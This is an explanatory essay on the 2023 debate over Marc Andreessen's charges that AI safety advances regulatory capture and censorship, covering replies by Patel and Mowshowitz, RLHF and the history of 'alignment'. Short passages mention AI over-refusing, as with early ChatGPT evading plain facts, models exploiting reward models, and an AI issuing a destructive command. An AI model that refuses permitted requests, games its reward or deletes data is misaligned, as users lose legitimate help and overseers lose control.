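# How AI safety researchers answered the 2023 charges of censorship and regulatory capture

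## What investors accused AI safety of in June 2023

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One part of the field, catastrophic-risk work, deals with mass-casualty misuse of AI and the chance that people lose control of it. In June 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published an essay accusing the field of helping the largest AI companies close their market to newcomers. He also accused it of bringing the speech rules of social media into a technology that he expected to run almost everything. He published a broader manifesto in October. Researchers and safety writers answered him, but both charges continued to come up in fights over AI bills and government policy up to 2026.

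### Washington in the spring of 2023

ChatGPT, a free chatbot from OpenAI, gives convincingly human-like answers to questions. Teachers worried about it first, because students used it to cheat. By May 2023, concerns had grown to include falsehoods, copyright and jobs (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had gone to the White House with other technology executives, and federal agencies had promised to use existing civil rights and consumer protection law against harmful AI products. Congress showed no immediate sign of writing sweeping new rules, though European lawmakers were already writing them.

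On 16 May a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* shows senator after senator regretting that Congress had acted too late on social media and saying it should not repeat the mistake. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences. Licensing here means that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. Altman said OpenAI had been calling for it. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not think the country needed a new agency, but she accepted that some tools might need a licence. The law firm Pillsbury named four senators, three Democrats and Graham, who backed the idea of a federal AI agency that day.

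Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders had not. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short sentence might open up discussion.

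The one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI proposed no law, agency or licence. But professors had signed it alongside the heads of companies that stood to be regulated, and one of those heads, OpenAI's Sam Altman, had told the Senate two weeks earlier that he would welcome licensing. Andreessen called this a case of "Baptists and bootleggers", economists' term for sincere reformers and people who stand to profit supporting the same regulation.

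### The essay

Marc Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). On 6 June, a16z published his essay of nearly 7,000 words on its website. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) covers five fears, of which he accepted only the last: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. Ten days later, he and Martin Casado, another partner at the firm, argued for letting the free market decide AI's future in a recorded conversation, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023).

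He explained the timing to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He said that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that the demands for regulation had got to a point where he could not let them continue. Shin (2023) noted that month, in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, that no regulation of AI was in force and that the European Union's AI Act was only a proposal. Andreessen was therefore mostly making two predictions about what AI regulation would become. Because they have different premises, one can be right while the other is wrong.

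### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when rules that governments make in the public's name serve the industry, or the leading firms, that they govern. Andreessen's account of how this happens rests on a model from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s and was surprised to find that the industries concerned did not always oppose the costly ones. Some feared he would succeed in getting rid of those rules. He concluded that firms want protection from competition, technological change and losses, and that a carefully built regulation can provide it while the public sees only a public purpose. The model's name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold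 alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competition for a day.

Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* stated the claim more precisely: social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, and neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. Bootleggers care far more about a rule's details than its principle, so they would back a ban on Sunday sales but never one on Sunday drinking. Yandle's main example was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers in every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, whose western rivals now got no credit for mining cleaner coal.

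Yandle's list of clues is useful because anyone can hold it up against a bill: stricter duties for new entrants than for existing firms, grandfather clauses, a required technology where a performance standard would have done. Sometimes, he adds, a plain limit on output is enough. When courts and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to protect the northern spotted owl, the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned its own land, saw quarterly earnings rise by 81%. (A cap on how large a model anyone may train would be a limit of roughly that sort.)

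Andreessen moves the story from Sunday closing to national Prohibition in the 1920s and recasts the parts. Step by step, his argument runs like this:

1. Some people who call for AI rules sincerely believe that AI threatens disaster. These are the Baptists.
2. Others are chief executives of AI companies, who would make more money if the rules shut out startups and open-source developers. These are the bootleggers.
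3. When both campaign for the same rules, the bootleggers get what they want, because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive.
4. The drive for AI regulation is a campaign of this kind.

Andreessen concludes that regulation will produce a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", whatever the Baptists intended. He says outright that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, so someone badly frightened of AI could accept the whole argument.

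His evidence is thin, though. The a16z essay works through only one example, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote banking law after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted the law, and they are now much larger. Yandle would have started with the law's provisions, and Andreessen names none that favoured large banks over small ones. Banks can also grow after a law passes for unrelated reasons.

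Andreessen's claim that bootleggers win also goes further than the theory he borrows. Yandle calls his model a footnote to the work of the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman. He takes from Peltzman the point that no interest group fully controls regulators, who balance the demands on them and so serve at least part of the public interest. Andreessen writes in one sentence that bootleggers "often" get their way and in another that they win. The weaker claim is better supported. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, finds the alliance in every administration its author served or studied, but says the kind of Baptist argument that prevails varies greatly with who is in office.

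The capture argument therefore applies to an actual AI rule only if three conditions hold. The rule must burden startups or open-source developers more than the incumbents, the companies already leading the market (here chiefly OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic). Some of those incumbents must want the provisions that create this disadvantage, which is more than speaking well of regulation at a hearing. Safety advocates must also support those provisions, or at least not oppose them, because advocates who fight to exempt small developers would give the incumbents little political cover.

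By that test, the evidence from May 2023 was mixed. Altman welcomed licensing, IBM's witness resisted a new agency, and Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement. "Big tech wants this" was therefore too crude a description even then, though the split among large firms does not refute the argument, since one well-placed "bootlegger", a firm that profits from regulation, may be enough.

### The censorship argument

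Online platforms use the phrase "trust and safety" for the work of setting and enforcing rules on what users may post. Its main tool is content moderation: removing, blocking or restricting particular speech or outputs because of what they say. AI alignment, as researchers use the term, is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Andreessen applies the word "alignment" to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and reserves "safety" for those who fear that AI will kill everyone. His argument depends on that usage:

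1. Every platform that carries or generates speech will restrict some of it. Child pornography and incitement to violence are his examples, and he does not object to restricting them.
2. Once a framework for restricting even the worst speech exists, government agencies and activist groups demand ever more restriction.
3. "AI alignment" is such a framework, and it brings the concern with hate speech, misinformation and algorithmic bias over from social media.
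4. AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so rules on its output will matter far more than rules on social media did.

He concludes that a small, unrepresentative group is about to decide what AI may say while pretending to protect people, and he urges readers not to "let the thought police suppress AI".

He had some evidence for the charge of censorship. The senators did approach AI through their experience with social media. In the Tech Policy Press transcript, Senator Christopher Coons describes training methods as ways to stop a model producing harmful content, and asks whether giving the model a set of values would work better. Altman answers that both approaches do the same thing. He mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and says that society should set wide bounds within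 which each user picks a value system. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation among the immediate risks of AI in the press release that announced the extinction statement. Chatbots were also already refusing some requests. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, reported that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from answering hateful, violent or adult prompts, and that conservatives such as Elon Musk complained of "woke" AI.

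Gordon also noticed that Andreessen cited no specific case of AI censorship that had gone too far. Andreessen's evidence came from social media, and he asked readers to apply it to AI.

The slippery slope is the weakest part of the argument. Andreessen insists that it is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", yet in the same passage he allows for exceptions, with links to Twitter and the newsletter service Substack. As Gordon points out, Twitter had rolled back many of its earlier moderation decisions after Musk bought it, and had let Donald Trump return. If a change of owner can reverse the process, it is not inevitable. And if every platform must restrict something, and any restriction grows without end, then opposing alignment would not prevent creeping censorship. Neither objection rules out the more modest claim that frameworks for restricting speech attract pressure to widen them,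 and that the pressure often works.

That claim can be tested. Supporting it would require cases in which the mechanisms safety researchers build, or the laws they ask for, end up governing lawful opinion. One clear case would be officials stretching a rule about bioweapons to cover political speech. Another would be a government using its power over AI companies to change what their models say on contested subjects. Andreessen has "coastal elites" in mind as the people applying the pressure, but the argument is the same whatever their politics.

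### "Paid to be doomers"

Alongside the two arguments about consequences, Andreessen questioned the motives of the "doomers", his word for those who expect AI to bring catastrophe. He wrote that impugning people's motives is not enough and that he would not normally do it, but he did so here because he considered their position unscientific and extreme. He argued that some builders of AI confess guilt to claim credit for important work, that some of the alarmed belong to what he called a cult, and that some do it for a living. He wrote that "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher" are now professions whose members "are paid to be doomers", and that anyone with a salary or grant for fostering AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger".

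The bootlegger model Andreessen uses doesn't quite fit AI safety researchers. A bootlegger profits from a rule because it removes his competitors, but a university researcher gains nothing from a cartel of AI vendors. If money biases a researcher's judgement, it does so because alarm may attract grants, whether or not any rule passes. To support the charge, Andreessen would have to show that researchers' opinions followed their funding, and account for those who could have earned more by building the systems they warn about.

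The suspicion of self-interest applies to investors as well. Thompson began the Stratechery interview by saying that he had mostly avoided venture capitalists as guests because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", or argue for their own holdings. Andreessen joked that of course none of the other guests did that, and said that he tried not to bring up specific companies. He ends his essay by promising that his firm will back as many AI engineers as it can. A financial interest, whether an investor's holdings or a safety researcher's salary, is a reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

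### What Andreessen wanted instead

Andreessen's plan follows from his fear of a cartel. He argues that large AI companies should build as fast as they can, but without government protection from competition. Startups should be free to build just as fast, and should get no government help either. Open-source AI, which includes models that anyone can download and run, should face no regulatory barriers.

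He relied on existing laws to deal with misuse. Hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he proposed banning any harmful use found to be still legal. He also wanted governments and companies to use AI for defence, for instance against cyberattacks and biological threats. He suggested countering faked videos with cryptographic signatures, which people could use to prove that real material is real. He also wanted the United States and its allies to achieve global dominance in AI before China did.

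Thompson asked whether that last aim was compatible with open source. Andreessen replied that Chinese espionage was so thorough that China probably received nightly updates from the American laboratories anyway. He was more willing to accept controls on hardware. If the United States could keep China five years behind in advanced chips, he said, that was "fair enough", though he doubted it would work for long.

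The plan would avoid a licensed cartel, but how much it offers the Baptists depends on what they fear. Criminal law deters people who expect to face punishment, and defensive AI might stop some of the rest. Neither obviously addresses a system that has escaped its operators' control. Andreessen replies that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it cannot decide to turn on anyone. He may be right, but the capture and censorship arguments don't support that claim, and without it his case against new rules is seriously incomplete. When Thompson asked what could change his mind, Andreessen said it would be an AI that one day started doing devious things it had decided on for itself.

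## The first replies, June 2023

Andreessen's first critics mostly attacked his claim that AI has no goals and so cannot turn on anyone. They spent much less time on his charges of regulatory capture and censorship. Several of them admired technology and distrusted regulators almost as much as he did, and they conceded part of both charges early.

### Patel on who controls AI

Dwarkesh Patel's *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023) appeared on 13 June, a week after Andreessen's essay. Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, complained that Andreessen had offered aphorisms instead of arguments. He also accused Andreessen of confusing misalignment with the trust and safety work of online platforms.

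Andreessen had described AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Patel called it "obviously false" that you will completely control any system you build, and thought a hacker like Andreessen should know that. He wrote that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want a meltdown, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. Wuhan was a bad example because it assumes a disputed theory of where Covid-19 came from, and a reader objected to it. But Chernobyl is enough to make his point, because people built, owned and ran the reactor and it still melted down.

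However, a reactor that melts down isn't working against anyone. To get from accidents to catastrophe, Patel needed a further premise about how capable AI will be, and he described it as "potentially more powerful than any human". One reader objected that Andreessen had only promised to augment human intelligence. Another replied that this power follows from everything Andreessen expects AI to do. The second reader was right. When Andreessen warns about censorship, he expects AI to become the control layer for everything in the world, but when he discusses extinction, he says it will no more come alive than a toaster. The toaster comparison doesn't fit a system important enough to censor, and a system that runs everything could do great damage without being alive.

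Readers fought in the comments under Patel's essay about a harder question, whether such a system would have goals of its own. One argued that a language model trained to reduce its errors at predicting the next word picks up grammar, logic and problem-solving because these help, and that it might pick up harmful aims in the same way. That is plausible, but the argument needs evidence that training produces aims as well as skills. A defender of Andreessen replied that rules based on such stories were like regulating lasers in case somebody builds one that eats through the Earth's core. Another reader said that governments certainly would discuss that laser if most leading experts thought it was a real risk. The defender called this an appeal to authority and asked about the experts who disagreed.

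Patel also wrote that much of the harm from China developing AI first would come from its probably giving no thought to alignment. If so, an American company that raced ahead without solving alignment would cause much of the same harm. One reader argued that China does care about alignment, because its government wants AI that conforms to its political agenda and will tolerate nothing less, and "That's alignment." The reader meant to correct Patel about China but also restated Andreessen's fear of censorship. A method that makes a system do what its designers intend will also work for designers who intend to censor. Patel's distinction between misalignment and trust and safety describes what people worry about, but doesn't settle what others could do with their methods.

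Patel agreed with Andreessen that people overstate the danger of AI misinformation and that naive regulation of AI would do more harm than good. Andreessen had treated fear of misinformation and fear of losing control of AI as parts of one campaign, and Patel was a useful counterexample because he held the second fear and largely dismissed the first. But he spoke only for himself, and Hendrycks, for one, had counted misinformation among AI's immediate risks.

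His agreement on regulation did not answer the regulatory capture argument, and some of his readers raised it. One asked about the financial interest that some pro-regulation experts had in "cementing their lead via regulation". Another claimed that the whole public debate existed only because giant companies wanted to protect their cartel.

Andreessen does not seem to have welcomed the exchange, since a reader regretted that he had been "so quick to block". He did talk to other critics, including Sam Harris. Their conversation, *Debating the Future of AI* (2023), came out on 28 June and covered the alignment problem, dangerous information and regulation.

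### The dial of progress

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, also began by rebutting Andreessen point by point. In *AI #15* (2023), his issue for the week of the essay, he said he had written detailed responses to it and to a post by the economist Tyler Cowen, who had criticised the extinction statement. He said he greatly respected both men, but he deleted the responses when he "realized that was completely missing the point". He called their arguments "remarkably terrible" and promised to explain what he thought was going on.

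Mowshowitz was an enthusiastic user of AI himself. The same issue collects practical uses for chatbots, and mentions an eating-disorder hotline that had replaced people with a bot and failed embarrassingly. He thought that if such failures never happen, "you're moving too slowly and being too risk averse".

The explanation came the following week in an essay called "The Dial of Progress". It sets out what he believed Cowen, Andreessen and people like them were thinking:

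1. A society makes countless small decisions about what people may do without permission, in AI, energy, housing and everything else. Together these decisions act like one dial. With the dial high, people build things and the economy grows. With it low, they must first satisfy everyone who holds a veto, and growth stops.
2. Public debate in 2023 cannot handle a separate dial for each technology. Anyone who asks for free building in general and caution about one dangerous thing ends up, in effect, asking for more restriction everywhere.
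3. Talk of extinction risk therefore turns the whole dial down, and it doesn't even buy safety. The new AI rules will "favor insiders" and restrict everyday uses without guarding against the real danger.
4. A civilisation with the dial too low will perish. The right response is to cheer for progress by whatever means work, and to judge an argument by what it does to the dial. Whether each point is accurate matters much less.
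5. Useful work on extinction risk can still go on, but quietly, among officials and experts.

The third step contains much of Andreessen's capture argument. Mowshowitz attributes it to the people he is describing, so it isn't quite his own admission, but he adds that he finds the model incomplete and that a single dial "somewhat exists" in practice. A week earlier, he wrote in *AI #15* that lots of jobs are about "rent seeking and regulatory capture", which suggests that he saw capture as an ordinary part of economic life. He did not say how an AI rule could avoid it.

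His main evidence for the dial was Covid-19. He thought the best policy would have weighed the costs and benefits of each measure separately, but one camp always wanted to do more, the other wanted to return to normal, and they fought over a single setting. He quoted an exchange from 31 March 2020 between Cowen and another economist, Robin Hanson. Hanson wanted to allow small groups to infect themselves deliberately and then isolate, so that the disease would spread at a controlled pace, and he objected when Cowen attached Hanson's name to the weak Dutch lockdown. Cowen answered that politics would turn Hanson's idea into much the same thing, because "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent".

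Mowshowitz thought the pandemic also showed the limits of this view. Advice about masks, surfaces, meeting outdoors and singing did grow more sensible, which he credited to people who kept supporting the sensible version of a measure while opposing the dumb one. He then imagined learning that Covid had a 50% chance of mutating into a threat to human survival unless the whole world suppressed it. In this scenario, hardly anyone believes you, slightly harsher rules would barely help, and the effort that might work is far beyond what is politically possible. He asked what you should have done and answered only, "Good question." This is close to how he saw his own position on AI, a problem that the dial view does not solve.

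If Mowshowitz controlled the dial of progress, he would turn it all the way up, even though he thinks AI may well kill everyone. He argued that a prosperous, hopeful society would make better decisions about AI, and that people would feel less pressure to push AI as fast as possible if they could build houses and power stations freely. He suspected that Cowen and Andreessen were losing the fight for progress nearly everywhere else and had come to see AI as their last hope.

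Mowshowitz therefore proposed some trades, which he called speculations. Both sides would drop the slogans and try to work out how far the one-dial theory is true. People worried about extinction would put more of their effort into targeted private measures, and the enthusiasts would privately support those measures in talks with AI companies and officials. Those worried would also call less often for a slowdown and more often for heavy investment in safety. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that every dollar spent on making AI more capable should be matched by a similar sum for making sure it does not kill us. Mowshowitz saw nothing close to that ratio, even at Anthropic. Those worried would also campaign for progress in housing, energy and immigration, and the enthusiasts would give those causes some of their attention too. He advised Cowen, who had said he was tired of talking about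 extinction, to decline the subject politely instead of making bad arguments about it.

The metaphor attracted attention outside AI safety. EconTalk (2023), an economics podcast that had recently interviewed Andreessen, recorded an episode with Mowshowitz on 27 June. The host, Russ Roberts, said nobody had written about such a dial before. He used it as an example of human creativity and asked whether ChatGPT could have come up with it. Mowshowitz thought ChatGPT had no hope of doing so unprompted, but might produce something interesting if someone described the phenomenon and asked for a metaphor.

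### Objections to the dial

Many of the essay's readers liked the model, but some thought it far too generous. In the comments on Mowshowitz's Substack, one reader thought it more likely that Cowen and especially Andreessen were doing "normal motivated reasoning" and had settled on their conclusions long before they looked at the arguments. Another suggested that Cowen was secretly coaching the people he criticised to make better arguments. Mowshowitz thought this explanation too clever, because Cowen's advice was so odd. For instance, Cowen had asked why car dealers in Republican states had not signed the extinction statement, given how much political influence they have.

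The same reader pointed out that Cowen makes careful distinctions on other subjects, such as immigration. Mowshowitz replied that going too far on immigration creates a backlash against progress generally, and that the theory "doesn't allow actual zero nuance". This makes the theory hard to test, because if blunt arguments are evidence of the dial and careful ones are also consistent with it, almost anything Cowen writes will fit.

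A different reader observed that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and don't count such weapons as "progress". That objection challenges the second step of the model. If the public can already put nuclear weapons in a separate category, it might do the same for the most dangerous AI systems, and warning about them need not hurt housing or energy. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, also disputed the Covid history. The commenter argued that officials had told people masks didn't work when they could have said that masks were scarce and nurses needed them first. In the commenter's view, the public could have coped with the detail, but the elites had assumed otherwise and dumbed it down.

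Some commenters accepted the idea of the dial but drew other conclusions. One thought that cheering for progress on highly capable AI still made no sense, because it would arrive within about a decade anyway and a short delay made a good outcome more likely. Another worried about the trade-off in moving work out of public view, arguing that a mass movement against AI might appear whether or not the experts wanted one, and that it would be stupider if they had stayed out of it. Hanson complained that Mowshowitz had described him as expecting human extinction, when he expected humans to have descendants who had changed a great deal. Mowshowitz apologised for not checking and rewrote the passage, though Hanson still thought the new version overstated how far those descendants' values would differ from ours.

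Andreessen's remarks that month provide a rough check on the theory. He said he wrote because of the mood in Washington, so he clearly had politics in mind. But he also accepted limits on China's access to chips, on harmful uses of AI and on the worst kinds of speech. If he had been convinced that the public can only hear "more" or "less", he probably wouldn't have mentioned those exceptions. He may have been arguing for his investments, or he may just have believed what he wrote.

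Even a correct account of Andreessen's motives would not have answered his arguments. Mowshowitz accused people who treat arguments as weapons of "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for explaining why an opponent is wrong without first showing that he is. Mowshowitz's "The Dial of Progress" makes a kinder version of the same mistake. Mowshowitz wrote that some of the enthusiasts' arguments had obvious, decisive replies, but he had already deleted his own replies. A reader who found Andreessen convincing would have learned why Andreessen might exaggerate, but very little about where he was wrong. To his credit, Mowshowitz asked the other side to correct him and to try a similar account of people like himself.

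### Investors who disagreed

The essay also divided investors. A week later, Point Nine, a venture capital firm that funds AI startups, published *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. Its author agreed "100%" with Andreessen about the benefits of AI, from tutoring to medicine, but called the essay "riddled with ad hominem arguments". The only argument he could find about the danger itself was that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and he thought that short claim contained a remarkable number of questionable assumptions. He wrote that he would "genuinely LOVE" to hear a real counterargument. He also endorsed a reply by another investor, Albert Wenger.

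The author had a financial interest much like Andreessen's but saw the risk differently, which is a reason to hesitate before attributing Andreessen's essay to his holdings alone. But a few investors are too small a sample to show how common that view was in the business. The rejoinder also relies on famous names, including Hinton, Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It explains the danger with the familiar story of an AI told to make paperclips that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Point Nine did not address capture or censorship.

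A private-equity investor who said he was not an AI expert posted a longer reply on LessWrong. He answered Andreessen's reliance on existing criminal law by pointing out that laws against murder have not ended murder. New AI laws would not stop every violation either, so the argument has to be that some rules could prevent a disaster, when punishment afterwards would be useless. He also denied that a free market would spread the gains widely, and expected power to shift towards capital and whoever controls AI. This bears on the capture charge in a way the other replies missed, because he expected a free market to produce much the same concentration of power that Andreessen feared from a government-created cartel.

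On the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement, a member asked for counterarguments because the essay was spreading quickly to Andreessen's 1.2 million Twitter followers. One commenter replied that he had overstated the benefits as well, since commanders who got better advice from AI would also kill people on the other side more accurately. Elsewhere, commenters cited his firm's cryptocurrency investments as a reason to distrust him, using his own method of judging a claim by who profits from it.

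### The price of agreeing on regulation

Patel and Mowshowitz were more believable because they admitted things that hurt their side. It was hard to call Patel a censor after he had dismissed most of the worry about misinformation, or to call Mowshowitz an enemy of progress when he wanted as much of it as possible. Roberts's invitation shows that a market-minded audience was willing to listen.

If ordinary AI regulation tends to do harm and favour insiders, the obvious conclusion is Andreessen's view that governments should leave AI alone. Anyone who accepts the premise but rejects that conclusion needs an example of a rule that would work differently. Mowshowitz offered to look for better "implementations and details" with people who doubted that any existed, but he described none.

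His proposed trades also had a drawback. Moving the effort towards private work with AI companies and key officials might have calmed the public argument, but it would have made the details of policy harder for outsiders to see, and in Yandle's model bootleggers care most about those details. People who already suspected a deal between safety advocates and the largest companies would have had more reason to suspect one.

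Mowshowitz was also less neutral between large companies and open developers than his remarks about insiders suggest. In *AI #15* he sided with Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had written to Meta with Senator Josh Hawley about its release of LLaMA, a language model whose trained parameters had become available for others to run. Meta was one of the largest companies in the industry, but the senators' complaint was about openness, and pressure against open release affects the startups and independent developers who build on such models.

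## Is preventing an AI catastrophe a form of content moderation?

Patel accused Andreessen of confusing misalignment with trust and safety, but he said little about how the two differ. Content moderation concerns what a system may say, while catastrophic-risk work concerns what it can do and whether people can still stop it. A company learns almost nothing about whether its chatbot is dangerous by cleaning up the chatbot's language. A chatbot that refuses every crude joke could still help a criminal break into a power company's computers, and one that swears at all its users may never be capable of anything worse.

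Restricting a language model's output doesn't always restrict speech, even though the model only produces text, because companies now connect models to other software that carries out the text as commands. If a model writes a command that deletes a hospital's backups, the deletion causes the harm, even if nobody reads the command. Blocking that command is closer to restricting someone's access to the hospital's computers than to removing a post.

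Alignment researchers want AI systems to do what their designers intend, which is different from deciding what opinions those systems may express. If the researchers succeed, one company could sell a chatbot that argues about abortion, another could sell one that changes the subject, and customers could choose between them. A researcher can want developers to have that control without caring which chatbot they build. An aligned chatbot could have no restrictions on opinion, and a heavily censored one could still be beyond its maker's control.

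Some of the people Andreessen was attacking kept the two concerns apart. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, complained in *AI #15* that companies were clamping down on bad outputs in ways that "cripple many valuable use cases", even though most of those outputs did little harm. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who sees no plausible way for AI to kill us all, doubted in his critical notes on Andreessen's essay that the people worried about AI were the same people who wanted speech codes on social media. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI will probably cause human extinction and who "ain't exactly woke". Yudkowsky is only one example, and Hendrycks did worry about misinformation, so the two groups overlap, but less than Andreessen thought.

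Jacobs also noticed that Andreessen promised "infinitely helpful" AI tutors and assistants but put "harmful" in scare quotes. If people can agree on what helps a child, they can presumably also agree on some things that harm one.

### Andreessen's history of the words

Andreessen used "safety" for fears of extinction and "alignment" for worries about speech. To justify this, he wrote in the a16z essay that "AI alignment" had recently replaced "AI safety", and that the people afraid of extinction were frustrated and now wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". He was right about the frustration, but his history of "alignment" was almost backwards.

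The word "alignment" caught on among people worried about machines smarter than humans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, had called its goal "Friendly AI" since 2001 and wanted a new name by 2014. In a forum discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone involved in the choice recalled that Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to MIRI that year. Russell later told a questioner that he had not coined the name, so its origin remains unclear. Drafts of MIRI's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI's first paper to use the term was "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

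Andreessen thought the word "alignment" revealed the field's real aim: "Alignment with what? Human values." But MIRI had dropped "value" from Russell's phrase "value alignment" because it didn't want people to think that teaching a machine human values was the whole problem.

The term "AI alignment" took several years to spread. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, according to a timeline in *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. A newsletter and a research forum took it up in 2018, and Wikipedia's editors followed in April 2020. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

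Many researchers used "safety" much more loosely than Andreessen's account suggests. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* does fit his account, since it discusses safety in terms of whether an artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities or better, would kill more than a billion people. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, traces the word's adoption to around 2015. The author sees this as an attempt to make work on extinction respectable by broadening it to include problems like self-driving car crashes. In 2021, two years before Andreessen gave the opposite account, the same author wrote in a PhD thesis that "AI alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to the risk of extinction than "safety" was.

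However, the term "alignment" never referred only to human survival. MIRI's 2014 agenda applied it to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and others used it for any system that tries to do what its operators want. By the second definition, a chatbot that insults customers against its maker's wishes is misaligned. Companies that spoke of "aligning" their chatbots were therefore using the word correctly, though they applied it to a small problem, the one the public could see.

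In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper quotes a warning from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano worried that companies would use alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people frustrated by them would turn against alignment itself. About six months later, Andreessen turned against alignment in more or less this way.

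"Notkilleveryoneism" was a joke with a serious purpose. "Safety" had come to include preventing car crashes and "alignment" to include manners, so some researchers wanted a label that no company would use to describe a polite chatbot. In March 2023, a post from MIRI (2023) used the new word and "alignment" for the same thing, referring to an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". Andreessen's history assigned the two words to rival camps, but even his own links suggest otherwise. His passage about the new word links to a forum post whose title says that it "sounds dumb", and to a Future of Life Institute page on aligning AI with human values. The non-profit's president, Max Tegmark, had just compared the debate over AI to *Don't Look Up*, a satire about people who ignore an approaching comet.

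Other attempts at a clearer name included "existential safety" and later "AI security", which some government institutes also adopted.

### How RLHF works

A field can have an innocent name and still build tools for censors, and RLHF is the obvious candidate. Companies vary the details, but the standard version goes like this:

1. A company starts with a model that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. The model can continue a recipe or a racist rant equally well.
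2. People write examples of good answers, and the company trains the model to imitate them.
3. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt. Raters compare them and choose the better one, usually following written guidelines from the company.
4. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and an answer that leads by two points has a chance of about 88%.
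5. The company adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average of r − βD, where D measures how far the model has drifted from the version in step 2 and β sets how heavily the drift counts against it. Without this penalty, the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

A model might be asked for a racial slur, a defence of a lawful but unpopular opinion on immigration, and instructions for building a bomb. If the raters prefer a refusal each time, and the reward model learns to score it two points higher, Step 5 will make all three refusals more likely by the same arithmetic. The raters may have found the slur insulting, the opinion objectionable and the bomb dangerous, but the formula doesn't include those reasons. If the company rewrites its guidelines, the same procedure can produce a model that gives the slur, defends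 the opinion and refuses only the bomb instructions.

A model trained to refuse one question may also avoid others that merely sound similar, so the effects spread beyond the examples the raters saw. Early versions of ChatGPT, for example, could be evasive about whether men are taller than women on average. A company's good intentions are therefore not a complete defence, because it may suppress a plain fact when it wants only to prevent insults.

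In one of their early experiments with human feedback, Christiano and his colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise easily but would struggle to define in code. They were not trying to suppress opinions, but we can't predict from the method's history how a company or a government will use it now.

Some people who worried about AI getting out of control disliked this kind of training for their own reasons. Mowshowitz quoted the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who called training a model to be harmless "a double-edged sword". To stop determined users from doing harm, a model must work out what they are planning and outmanoeuvre them. This may require it to get better at planning towards its own goals, which Belrose thought was dangerous. Another commentator, Janus, had seen similar behaviour in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes inferred hostile intentions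 in its users while following its rules.

A chatbot needs very little planning to refuse an ordinary request, such as one to write a slur, so the argument applies better to future systems that actively police their users. Still, the argument gives people who fear losing control of AI a reason to oppose some content restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account of a single campaign.

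### What the safety groups asked for

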